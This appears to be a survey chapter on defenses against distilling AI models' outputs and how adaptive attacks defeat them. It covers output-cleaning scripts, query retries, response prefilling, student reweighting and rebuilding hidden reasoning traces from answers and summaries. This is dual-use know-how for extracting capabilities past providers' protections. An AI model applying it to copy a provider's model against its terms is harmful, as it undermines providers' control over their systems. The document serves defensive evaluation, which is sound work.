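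Testing on a passive student would have led a provider to choose ModelGuard-W. Also testing against D-DAE would have made the defense look even better, because the student performed worse with D-DAE's repairs than without them. The lookup-table attack then removed nearly all of ModelGuard-W's protection, so its success against D-DAE was poor evidence that it would withstand another adaptive attack.

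ModelGuard-S held up because it gives the same reply to many pictures. It keeps a list of past replies for each label. When a new picture arrives, it returns the first reply on the list that is within the budget, and it adds a new one only if none is. A distiller who receives a shared reply can't tell which of the possible original outputs it replaced.

The order of the list matters. When Tang and colleagues returned the closest reply instead of the first, 2,335 of 50,000 pictures got a different reply when sent again, because the list had grown. Averaging the two replies cut the error in reconstructing those originals by about a third.

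They also proved a limit on any reconstruction. Suppose a distiller collects *N* replies, each with *C* probabilities, and *h* is the uncertainty about the originals *Y* that remains once the distiller has seen the replies. Then for any reconstruction *Ỹ*,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{Y} - Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{2h}{NC}\right)$$

The more uncertainty the defense leaves about the model's probabilities, the larger the minimum error of any attack that tries to recover them. This is the closest thing to a guarantee in this line of work, but a student can do well without recovering the probabilities. Under the strongest attack, the student facing ModelGuard-S kept 91 percent of its undefended accuracy on Caltech256, 78 percent on the bird photographs and 97 percent on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, so the top label alone is nearly enough to train a student.

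Customers still received the correct top label but lost some detail in the probabilities. Some customers use those probabilities to detect pictures unlike anything the classifier was trained on. They can't do this when the classifier returns only the top label, but with ModelGuard-S they still could, with acceptable reliability at moderate budgets. Tang and colleagues ran all these tests themselves and lacked the computing power to run the full version of their own attack.

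The two defenses that held up removed information, while the ones that failed mostly disguised it. This somewhat supports withholding a language model's reasoning rather than rewording it, although a distiller may be able to get similar reasoning elsewhere.

### Attackers who move second

Libon and colleagues found the same sequence in other parts of machine-learning security. Researchers tested a defense against attacks that weren't adapted to it, and later work broke it by adapting the attack. This happened to defenses against adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer), jailbreaks, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model will read). It also happened to the image cloaks that some artists apply to their work.

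In the image-classifier cases, adapting took few resources. D-DAE and the lookup-table attack needed no more images than a passive student did. Jandial and colleagues chose among 144 combinations of settings, plus a few extra for one dataset. Kundu and colleagues used a consumer graphics card.

Image cloaks are the closest parallel to altered text, because in both cases the defender hands over the protected material and someone else trains on it. A cloak changes a picture slightly so that an image generator trained on it fails to learn the artist's style. Similar cloaks for photographs of faces are meant to keep facial recognition systems from learning what a person looks like. The owner can't strengthen the cloak on a copy someone has already downloaded, but whoever has that copy can wait for a better tool to remove the cloak.

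A provider has the same problem with responses it has already sold. It can change future responses, but a distiller can keep the old ones and clean them whenever someone publishes a good method. Waiting hurts a distiller more than it hurts someone collecting faces, though, because a model's answers lose much of their value once better models are available, while a face identifies the same person for decades.

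### Whether the comparison is fair

A distiller can keep a classifier's top label and discard the rest of the reply, but no single part of a worked solution would suffice in the same way. Defenders have tried to exploit this before. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes a 2020 defense for machine translation that generates several candidate outputs and picks one meant to disrupt the student's training.

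A commercial provider can also keep its defense secret and change it often. Tang and colleagues assumed that the distiller knew the defense in detail and could run it. If a provider changed its method every week, a network trained to undo last week's version might be useless. This advantage is limited because D-DAE includes a component for identifying an unknown defense from its outputs. Providers also change what customers can access. For example, Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.6 no longer let customers write the opening words of a response, a feature that could help a distiller.

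Distillers of language models also get slower and more expensive feedback. A researcher with a small image classifier can train a student, see that it scores 3 percent and try something else the next day. Nobody could repeat the main training run of a large language model 144 times. A distiller can first train a small student on a sample, but the result may be misleading. The nasty teacher ruined MobileNetV2 but did much less damage to ShuffleNetV2, so a trial with either one would have poorly predicted the other's result.

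Raising the distiller's costs may also be enough, but most of these papers fixed the number of queries and reported the student's accuracy, so they give little evidence of how many extra queries would have recovered the lost accuracy. The successful attacks mostly required extra computation on the distiller's own machines, which the provider can't limit or charge for.

Other differences favor the distiller. Someone who collects mathematics solutions or programs can often tell which ones are wrong, and can then discard them or ask again. This is harder to do when copying an image classifier without the correct labels.

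Language-model distillers can also use an existing model to restate strange text plainly. D-DAE, by contrast, had to train a special network to recover the original probabilities, and a person looking at an altered list could not have told which numbers were false.

The track record is a good reason to distrust any result that comes only from passive students, and the word "undistillable" altogether. It is weaker evidence about how much protection altered text might keep. Some broken defenses remained partly effective. Prediction poisoning, for example, kept a 9-point effect when the provider was willing to give some wrong labels. An effect of that size might be worth having in a commercial product if honest customers hardly noticed the loss of quality.

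## Whether altered outputs hold against a student that adapts

In 2026, several teams tested altered text on adaptive students, whose trainers respond to the defense. In most tests, the student recovered much of what the defense had kept from a passive student. The most complete evidence is for antidistillation sampling, which steers a teacher toward tokens likely to harm a small proxy student.

### What a fair test has to specify

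A result against "a distiller" means little unless the researchers specify what that distiller can do. Libon and colleagues describe a distiller by its query budget *Q* (how many calls it can make), its data budget *D* (how many different prompts it can use) and its interface profile *P* (all the ways it can interact with the model).

A result for one interface may not hold for another, because interfaces differ in ways that can help or hinder a distiller. An interface may let customers set the temperature, continue a conversation or write the opening words of the model's response. The provider may filter, shorten or summarize the model's output, and may return only text or include token probabilities and tool calls.

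A distiller that can make more calls than it has prompts can ask again whenever an answer is wrong, while one with more prompts than calls has to pick the most useful prompts. Earlier studies sent each benchmark problem once, so the number of calls equaled the number of prompts, but a real distiller can send the same problem more than once.

Libon and colleagues treat all work on the distiller's own computers, including cleaning and training, as free because a provider can limit only calls to its model. This is a simplification, since rewriting a million long responses with a large model is expensive. In their main experiments, though, the cleaning took only a short script.

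### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues reused Savani and colleagues' setup of 5,231 GSM8K problems, a DeepSeek teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a Qwen proxy and a Llama student with 3 billion each. They focused on five defense strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of the problems, compared with about 90 percent without the defense. At the strong end of this range, a passive student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy.

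The defended teacher often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. In one published response to a word problem, it correctly calculates that Larry spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then fills the rest of the response with a column of "xD". The cleaning script collapses runs of five or more identical characters, deletes duplicate lines and reduces repeated phrases of up to six tokens to a single copy. It needs no extra model calls or knowledge of the defense.

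With this script alone, the student scored higher than it had before distillation at every strength in the range. Without the script, the student had scored lower than before distillation at the strongest settings, so the data had looked worthless to a distiller.

They also had GPT-4o mini mark tokens for deletion. Because it could only delete, it couldn't add knowledge of its own. When they combined this with the script, the student lost roughly as much accuracy as the teacher did. Discarding responses with wrong answers helped only slightly, and deleting the tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability made things worse, perhaps because those included the ones it most needed to learn.

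Next, the distiller could resend a problem up to twice if the answer was wrong. With the total fixed at 5,231 calls, this hardly helped, because every retry used a call that could have gone to a new problem. Larger budgets helped a lot. At the three weakest settings, 10,462 calls (two per problem) restored nearly all the accuracy that a student gets from ordinary temperature-sampled text. At the stronger settings, accuracy kept rising as the budget grew to four calls per problem.

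Finally, they let the distiller write the first word of every response, which was always "First". This added about 5 points to the student's accuracy at each query budget. With enough calls, the student came close to one trained on ordinary text at every strength in the range.

A single opening word can weaken the defense because the defense has the most effect where the teacher's probabilities are close together. Suppose the defense triples the weight of a harmful token. If the teacher gives the best token 50 percent and the harmful one 30 percent, the harmful token overtakes it. If the teacher gives them 90 and 5 percent, the best token stays well ahead. The teacher's probabilities are more concentrated after an ordinary opening word, so the defense changes fewer tokens. Anthropic's recent models block this attack, but DeepSeek's interface still allows it.

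### How many calls a distiller should get

The result depends heavily on the number of calls the distiller can make, so a test needs a principle for setting that number. Libon and colleagues propose the matched-utility budget, which gives the distiller as many calls per prompt as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. A defense that makes the teacher less accurate leads honest customers to retry, and a distiller can hardly be limited to fewer calls than they are.

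Suppose the defended teacher is right 70 percent of the time and each try is independent. The expected number of calls per prompt is then

$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

For 5,231 prompts, that comes to about 7,470 calls, or 43 percent more than the original test allowed.

The true figure is higher, because some problems are harder than others. If the teacher solves half the problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 45 percent of the time, its average is still 70 percent, but the expected number of calls is

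$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.95} + \frac{1}{0.45}\right) \approx 1.64$$

This raises the budget to about 8,570 calls. Libon and colleagues estimated the number from repeated sampling and counted only problems the teacher solved within 16 tries, so their own budgets are also too low. Even so, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. The budget grows along with the damage to honest customers, so a provider can't solve the problem by strengthening the defense.

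The principle assumes that customers know when an answer is wrong. A programmer can run tests, but someone who asks how far Jack drives in nine years presumably doesn't know the total. Many honest customers would accept a wrong answer and never make a second call. A distiller working through GSM8K, by contrast, has the answer key. For problems without one, the distiller would have to make extra calls to compare several answers, or pay someone to check them.

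### The distillation game

Allouah and colleagues held the number of calls fixed and changed only how much weight the student gives each response. They describe the contest as a game. The ordinary teacher assigns probabilities π_ref to possible responses, and the provider releases an altered version, π_rel. The student then concentrates on some of the released responses, which gives an effective training mix, π_eff. If *v*(*x*, *y*) measures how much response *y* to prompt *x* helps the student, the game is

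$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}}) \le \rho$$

The provider tries to minimize the value that the student can extract, and the student tries to maximize it. Each has a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts. The provider's limit keeps the defended teacher close to the ordinary one, so that customers still get good responses. The student's limit, *ρ*, restricts how selective the student can be. At *ρ* = 0 the student is passive. A larger *ρ* lets it favor some responses, but it can never train on a response that the provider didn't release.

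If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}\, e^{\eta v} \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{rel}}^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$$

The student multiplies each response's weight by a factor that grows with the response's value, and the teacher multiplies the response's probability by a factor that shrinks with that value. The constants *η* and *λ* in these factors depend on the two limits. In the experiments *η* was 0.5, so a response worth 4 units more than another got *e*² (about 7.4) times the weight.

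The student's trainer estimates a response's value by computing two gradients, one for the weight change that would reduce the student's loss on the target task and one for the weight change that training on the response would cause. The value is high when the two point the same way. It is the harm score from antidistillation sampling with its sign reversed, applied to a whole response. Putting this value into the teacher's formula gives the rule that antidistillation sampling approximates.

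### Mixing the student into the teacher

Allouah and colleagues also derived a cheaper defense from the same formula. They measured value by how much more probable a response is under the teacher than under a proxy student, *v* = log π_ref − log π_stu. A large gap suggests that the response contains something the proxy hasn't learned. With this value, the teacher's best response becomes

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\gamma(\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}})} = \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\; \pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma}$$

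This is called a Product-of-Experts, after an older technique that combines models by multiplying their probabilities. The weight *γ* was 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH. In practice, the provider applies the rule one token at a time, which requires one run of the proxy per token instead of two.

Suppose the teacher has written "Nine years contains" and gives "27" (four-month periods) a probability of 0.8 and "108" (months) a probability of 0.2. The proxy gives them 0.3 and 0.7. At *γ* = 0.65 and a temperature of 1, the scores are

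$$0.8^{0.35} \times 0.3^{0.65} \approx 0.42 \qquad\qquad 0.2^{0.35} \times 0.7^{0.65} \approx 0.45$$

After rescaling, "27" has a probability of about 0.48 and "108" about 0.52, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to take the longer route that the proxy would have taken. Both routes are correct here, but when the proxy gives a wrong step the higher probability, the same rule makes the teacher more likely to take that step.

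The table shows results at representative strengths, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Accuracy is in percent, and time is relative to the undefended teacher.

| | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defense | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 | 1.64 |
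| MATH, no defense | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 1.00 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 3.85 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered a passive student's score by about 23 points and an adaptive student's by only 5, while also lowering the teacher's by 5. This agrees with Libon and colleagues' finding that deleting tokens lowered student and teacher scores by about the same amount. Product-of-Experts lowered a passive student's score by 18 points and an adaptive student's by 7. The 2-point difference against an adaptive student is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so neither defense is clearly stronger, but Product-of-Experts adds far less running time.

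The MATH results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a separate experiment with commercial models, the same kind of student scored about 11 percent after training on questions and answers alone. Under either defense, a passive student scored below that and an adaptive student scored somewhat above it. Answers-only training and training on undefended traces gave scores only about 4 points apart, so MATH is a weak test of any defense for a student of this size.

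The adaptive student gained by giving less weight to bad responses, such as one that began a problem about a spaceship and then repeated the word "raiding". Its trainer also needs a separate set of examples for measuring the loss on the target task, which the passive student never uses. But the adaptive student didn't gain when trained on the undefended teacher's text, as it should have if those examples explained the improvement.

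In new runs, Allouah and colleagues tested whether simple filtering would work as well as an adaptive student. They discarded every response that contained an unexpected writing system or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's score by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against Product-of-Experts, but the adaptive student still scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher. Libon and colleagues' script may have worked better because it repaired responses and kept the correct solution that often precedes a loop.

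The defense's settings are also sensitive to the choice of proxy. When the researchers replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with one half that size and left the strength of antidistillation sampling unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 percent. Cutting the strength by about half restored it to 82 percent, and the adaptive student then scored 52 percent. A provider would notice this drop in the teacher's accuracy before release, but would have to retune the defense after changing the proxy.

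Defenders could still improve on these rules. The formulas give each side's best reply to a fixed opponent, and the tested defenses don't plan for a student that reweights. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies when the set of possible responses is finite. There, the teacher suppresses the most valuable responses especially hard, because an adaptive student would seek them out. They didn't test a defense based on this solution.

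### Training further after distillation

Commercial laboratories usually follow fine-tuning on collected text with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes its correct attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the effect of antidistillation sampling persists after this step.

The experiment used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion. The defense was tested at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original value. Right after distillation, students trained on defended text did worse than one trained on ordinary text, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap at the two lower strengths. The students at those strengths also outperformed one trained with reinforcement learning alone, so distilling from the defended text still helped. Only the highest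 strength had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher so inaccurate that it was hardly worth paying for.

A student doesn't have to solve a problem reliably for reinforcement learning to help. If it succeeds on 5 percent of its tries, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

The training program can reinforce a correct answer even if the student finds it only once. In experiments without a defense, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was especially good at raising the chance that a student eventually succeeds, while reinforcement learning was better at making success reliable. A defense that lowers the student's accuracy but still lets it find the answer occasionally may therefore only delay the student.

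Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and needs problems whose answers a program can check. A distiller training a student to give advice on drafting contracts has no such check. For mathematics and programming, though, a serious laboratory would probably use reinforcement learning anyway, so the defense wouldn't add much to its costs.

### Rewording, wrong answers and shorter responses

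Jiang's *DistillGuard* study is useful because its distiller is naive. It sends each prompt once and trains on the response, so a defense that fails against it is unlikely to work against a better distiller.

Jiang collected responses to 10,000 prompts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and trained a 7-billion-parameter student from the same family. The nine defenses were rewording at three strengths, deliberately wrong responses at three rates, two length limits and the removal of all reasoning. The mathematics and programming scores below are percentages, and the conversation score is out of 10.

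| Defense | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| Rewording, three strengths | 63.4–69.4 | 90.2–92.7 | 8.08–8.41 |
| Wrong responses to 5, 15 or 30 percent of prompts | 65.6–66.6 | 89.0–93.9 | 7.63–7.84 |
| Limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens | 64.4–67.4 | 89.0–93.3 | 8.10–8.11 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 |

Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics. The apparent gain in programming was four more problems out of 164, which is probably noise. Wrong responses hurt customers far more than the distiller. At a rate of 30 percent, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4 to about 60, while the student's fell by little more than a point.

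Rewording failed even at full strength, when the rewriting model could reorganize the whole response. This supports the view that a clear, correct explanation remains good training material in almost any wording. But Jiang didn't test antidistillation sampling or any other defense that searches for wording that harms a student, so the result provides little evidence about those defenses.

A larger problem is that the student was already a capable model. Jiang reports only that it originally did substantially better in mathematics than the 31.4 percent it reached after training without reasoning. If it started close to 67.8 percent, the undefended text had taught it almost nothing about mathematics, so there was little improvement for any defense to prevent. The experiment clearly shows that training on answers without reasoning can damage a capable student, but it is weaker evidence that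 the other eight defenses fail to stop a distiller from improving its student.

### When a defense shortens the response to two words

A response can be severely damaged without lowering the teacher's measured accuracy. The trace rewriting that Ma and colleagues proposed looked strong by that measure. On GSM8K, the teacher became slightly more accurate, while the Llama student's accuracy fell from 57.7 to 8.6 percent.

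Allouah and colleagues then examined 5,231 of the rewritten traces that the team released for training. The median length fell from 240 words to 2, and 72 percent had at most five words. The instruction chosen by the automatic search apparently led the rewriter to drop the explanation. The student's low score is therefore mostly evidence that withholding reasoning hinders distillation, and little evidence about whether a full explanation can be made hard to learn from.

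Allouah and colleagues measured readability directly by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. A person who graded 30 of the traces without knowing their origin gave scores that differed from the model's by 0.4 points on average. Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling did on both sets of problems. In one published example about empty airplane seats, the antidistillation sampling trace restates the question and repeats the word "raid", while the Product-of-Experts trace has four clear numbered steps.

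Automatic graders can miss damage too. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, another model graded the outputs of three defenses for coherence and gave the highest marks to DOGe, which retrains the teacher's final layer. Ngo and Chattopadhyay suspect the grader gave more weight to the fluent openings than to the later parts, which often broke down.

### Rewriting the steered styles

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested their own style-steering defense, which adds digressions, false starts, jargon or informal notes to responses sent to suspected distillers. It passed two of their three tests.

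In one test, the customer ordered the model to ignore any request for jargon and use plain English. This order stopped the jargon when the provider had asked for it in the prompt, but not when the provider had added the style to the model's internal activations. In that case, the model still used phrases such as "pecuniary remittance." In another test, an older paraphrasing program called DIPPER replaced words and reordered sentences. Students trained on its output still did worse than students trained on ordinary responses, because the digressions and false starts remained.

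The defense failed when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the responses. The model was instructed to keep every calculation, remove irrelevant sentences and write like one careful tutor, with no mention of the four styles. Students could easily learn from the rewritten responses. Three of the styles, once rewritten, were more useful than the rewritten informal notes. The authors think this is because the digressions, false starts and jargon had made the responses longer and more detailed, which gave the rewriter more material.

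The rewriter was larger than the 12-billion-parameter teacher and may have used its own ability to fill gaps, despite instructions not to recompute anything. A distiller with such a model could have asked it to solve the problems directly. Libon and colleagues avoided this difficulty by allowing the outside model only to delete tokens. In another test, they had the student itself rewrite the text, which also recovered much of the lost accuracy at moderate strengths.

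### What defenders can reply

Ngo and Chattopadhyay accept that a capable rewriter can undermine their defense, but argue that having to run one still raises a distiller's costs. This is a fair reply if raising costs is the aim, but none of these studies reports what cleaning or reweighting would cost at commercial scale. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also suggest tying the bad style more closely to the content, so that a rewriter can't separate the two. That would make false alarms more serious, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get a worse explanation.

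Some of the protection survives. A student that reweighted its data still lost 5 points of accuracy under antidistillation sampling, whereas raising the temperature enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy by the same amount as antidistillation sampling barely affects the student. A provider might accept a small lasting effect if it came without making the outputs worse for customers, but the teacher lost 5 points too.

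Newer defenses try to improve that trade-off. *Answer-then-Edit*, which edits finished traces, reports that DOGe lowers student performance by only 4.38 percent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* argues that a defense should keep the reasoning fluent as well as the answer correct. Both respond to real faults in earlier methods. But text that is better for customers is also easier for a distiller to use, so these methods need adaptive tests at least as much as the earlier ones did.

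*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) leaves the probabilities of each customer's responses unchanged and alters only how the random choices in different accounts relate to one another. In the simplest case, if two accounts send the same question, the provider can use the same random numbers for both and return the same response. Each customer sees a normal response, but a distiller with a hundred accounts gets less variety than it would if the random choices were independent.

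This would make it harder to spread retries across accounts, which is one way to get the extra calls that helped so much against antidistillation sampling. It wouldn't make any single response harder to learn from, and it wouldn't affect a distiller with one account. The paper leaves more advanced distillers to future work.

### From school problems to frontier models

The adaptive tests agree, but they cover a narrow range. Libon's and Allouah's teams both followed Savani and colleagues in using the same teacher, proxy and student, so their agreement is good evidence about that setup but much weaker evidence about others. The student in the reinforcement-learning test of antidistillation sampling had only half a billion parameters, and the largest students in the style-steering tests had 8 billion. Apart from Jiang's programming and conversation tests and some multiple-choice questions,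 nearly all the results concern school or competition mathematics. None of the experiments trained a student close to the size of a commercial frontier model.

A larger test could favor either side. A well-funded laboratory has better cleaning models than these academics used, and far more compute for reinforcement learning. But it would be collecting solutions to problems that its own models can't solve. A cleaning model can recognize a paragraph about cooking in a proof it doesn't understand, but may miss a subtly altered step. The laboratory may also lack an answer key to show which responses are worth a second try.

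Product-of-Experts might work less well for a frontier provider than it did in these tests, where the teacher had just over twice as many parameters as the proxy. On a problem that only the largest models can solve, giving a small proxy most of the weight would probably ruin the answer. A stronger proxy would reduce that damage but require more computation for every token.

### Questions to ask about the next defense

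1. How many calls could the distiller make, and with how many prompts? The number of calls should at least match what an honest customer would need.
2. Did the researchers test the interface that the provider actually sells, including any option to write the start of a response?
3. What did the student score before training, and what did it score after training on answers alone?
4. Did someone who understood the defense try to clean the text, reweight it and continue with reinforcement learning?
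5. If another model did the cleaning, could the distiller have learned just as much from that model without the teacher?
6. Did people read the defended responses, and did the researchers report their length and running time as well as the teacher's accuracy?
7. Does the defense do better than a higher temperature or Product-of-Experts at the same teacher accuracy?
8. Does the result hold for several students, several kinds of task and repeated training runs, including tasks on which the teacher is much better than any free model?

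## Whether a student can do without the hidden reasoning

In Jiang's *DistillGuard* tests, removing the reasoning hurt a student's performance in mathematics far more than any rewording did. But that student trained only on what was left, and a distiller can have another model write the missing reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) call this trace inversion in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, and conclude that hiding a model's reasoning trace may not protect its reasoning ability from distillers.

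### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Trace inversion needs a surrogate, which is an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. The target is the commercial model whose reasoning the provider hides. The method has three stages:

1. The distiller gives the surrogate 10,000 problems and keeps its traces and answers. Another model condenses each trace into a summary that imitates the style of the target's summaries. The distiller then trains an inversion model to write the full trace from the problem, the summary and the answer.
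2. The distiller sends the target 10,000 other problems and collects its summaries and answers. The inversion model writes a trace for each one.
3. The student trains on these problems, with the rebuilt trace and the target's answer as the text to imitate.

The inversion model's training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i} \log p_I(t_i \mid x, b, y, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where *x* is the problem, *b* the summary, *y* the answer and *t* the surrogate's trace. This is the ordinary distillation loss, except that the model sees the answer before it writes the reasoning. A stricter version leaves out *b*, for targets that return no summary.

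In one published example, the problem is to find the number *k* that makes one vector parallel to another. The summary from the target, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, contains only a plan to compute the two vectors, set them in proportion and solve. The rebuilt trace contains the working for those steps and a discussion of whether opposite directions count as parallel, and it ends with the target's answer of −1/3.

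Sending 10,000 problems to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28. The other stages ran on the researchers' own machines, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the inversion model.

### How closely rebuilt traces match real ones

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare a rebuilt trace with GPT-5.4 mini's real one, so Zhang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as a target. Its real traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. An inversion model trained on a much weaker surrogate wrote traces of about 5,000 tokens with summaries and 5,400 without.

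They measured similarity with a token-overlap score, which runs from 0 to 100 and ignores word order. The rebuilt traces scored 53 with summaries and 49 without. But any two solutions to the same problem share many words. Without inversion training, the same Qwen model scored 35 to 38 just by following a prompt, although its traces were only about a sixth as long as the real ones.

The real and rebuilt traces therefore have a lot in common, but the scores don't show that the rebuilt ones follow the same reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter to a distiller, who only needs the student to improve.

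### What the target's answers contributed

The table shows two students' accuracy, in percent, with GPT-5.4 mini as the target. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The small surrogate is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

| Training text | Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | Qwen 7B, JEEBench | Llama 8B, MATH-500 | Llama 8B, JEEBench |
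|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Target's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Target's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Small surrogate's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| Rebuilt traces, small surrogate | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |
| Rebuilt traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
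| Rebuilt traces, R1, no summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 16.6 |

Llama solved 42.1 percent of MATH-500 before any training. Training on summaries and answers lowered its score to 16.4 percent, while training on rebuilt traces raised it to 52.4 percent, a gain of about 10 points. Most of the 36-point gap between the two trained versions therefore comes from the harm done by the summaries.

R1 was also about as strong as the target, scoring 91.6 percent on MATH-500 against 91.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. Llama did better when trained on R1's free traces, at 59.6 percent, so a distiller with that student had no reason to pay for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored about 4 points higher on MATH-500 with the rebuilt traces than with R1's own, but no higher on JEEBench.

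The tests with the small surrogate are closer to what providers fear, because that surrogate was much weaker than the target, scoring 32.6 percent on JEEBench against the target's 85.1. Qwen scored 19.7 percent when trained on the small surrogate's own traces and 31.6 percent when trained on rebuilt ones. This 12-point difference is the best evidence in the paper that a student can gain some of a stronger target's ability from its answers and summaries. Still, training on the rebuilt traces left Qwen only about 3 points above its untrained score. The small surrogate itself scored higher than either student trained on those traces, on both tests and on programming, so the distiller would have paid to produce a worse model than the free one it started with.

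A campaign with more queries might do better. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 67.0 percent with 5,000 queries to 80.8 percent with 15,000.

Summaries help a distiller most when its surrogate is weak. When R1 was the target and the small model was the surrogate, rebuilt traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score to 36.3 percent with summaries, but only to 29.7 percent without them. Llama scored 24.2 percent with summaries and 16.3 percent without. Without summaries, both students stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting scores. A provider that hides even the summaries may therefore get real protection, as long as no open model comes close to its own.

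### Style and valid steps

A rebuilt trace gives the student the target's answer, some of the surrogate's knowledge, and practice at working in steps. The experiments above don't fully separate the effects of these three, but other research suggests that practice at working in steps accounts for part of the gain.

*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports another result from Lippmann and Yang's study of style, which the style-steering defense drew on. Students trained on synthetic traces that kept the style of good reasoning but reached wrong answers still improved on their base models, though less than students trained on versions with correct answers. In a related finding, *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student of R1 used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases about as often as R1 did.

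If students mainly need the style of the reasoning, providers can't keep it from them, because open models show it publicly. But a distiller who copies only the style gets little that is specific to the target model.

The steps also have to be mostly valid. Yu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by adding solutions with wrong final answers to the training data of four student models. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points when most of the steps were valid and fell when few were.

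Writing backward from an answer can produce bad steps. Suppose a problem asks for every solution to

$$\sqrt{(x-1)^2} = 2$$

and the target answers *x* = 3. A model asked to explain that answer may substitute 3, confirm that it works, and never discover that −1 works too. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which traces written to justify a known answer made worse training data, even after the researchers had discarded those with wrong final answers.

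### Later methods and conflicting results

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained a single model to rebuild traces for many targets without summaries. For each problem and response, they paired the real trace from an open model with an imitation that another model had written to fit the same response. They then trained their model to prefer the real one, using the loss

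$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{R(z^+)}{R_0(z^+)} - \log\frac{R(z^-)}{R_0(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here *z*⁺ is the real trace and *z*⁻ is the imitation. *R* is the model's probability for a trace, and *R*₀ is its probability before this training. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the real trace by 20 and lowers that of the imitation by 10, the bracket is 30 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

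The rebuilt traces reflected something specific to the target model. A judging model compared the target's real trace with two rebuilt ones, one from the target's own response and one from a different model's response with the same final answer. The judge preferred the trace rebuilt from the target's response 57 to 65 percent of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50 percent.

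Shen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 5,000 rebuilt traces for each of four open targets. It scored higher than the same student trained on the real traces in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science. The four science comparisons are weak evidence, because every student scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. In mathematics, the students trained on rebuilt traces scored higher in six of eight comparisons, with one training run each.

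Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when R1 was both surrogate and target. They suggest that real traces contain backtracking and dead ends that rebuilt traces mostly avoid. A small student may therefore lose little when a provider hides its model's abandoned attempts, although a larger one might learn more from them.

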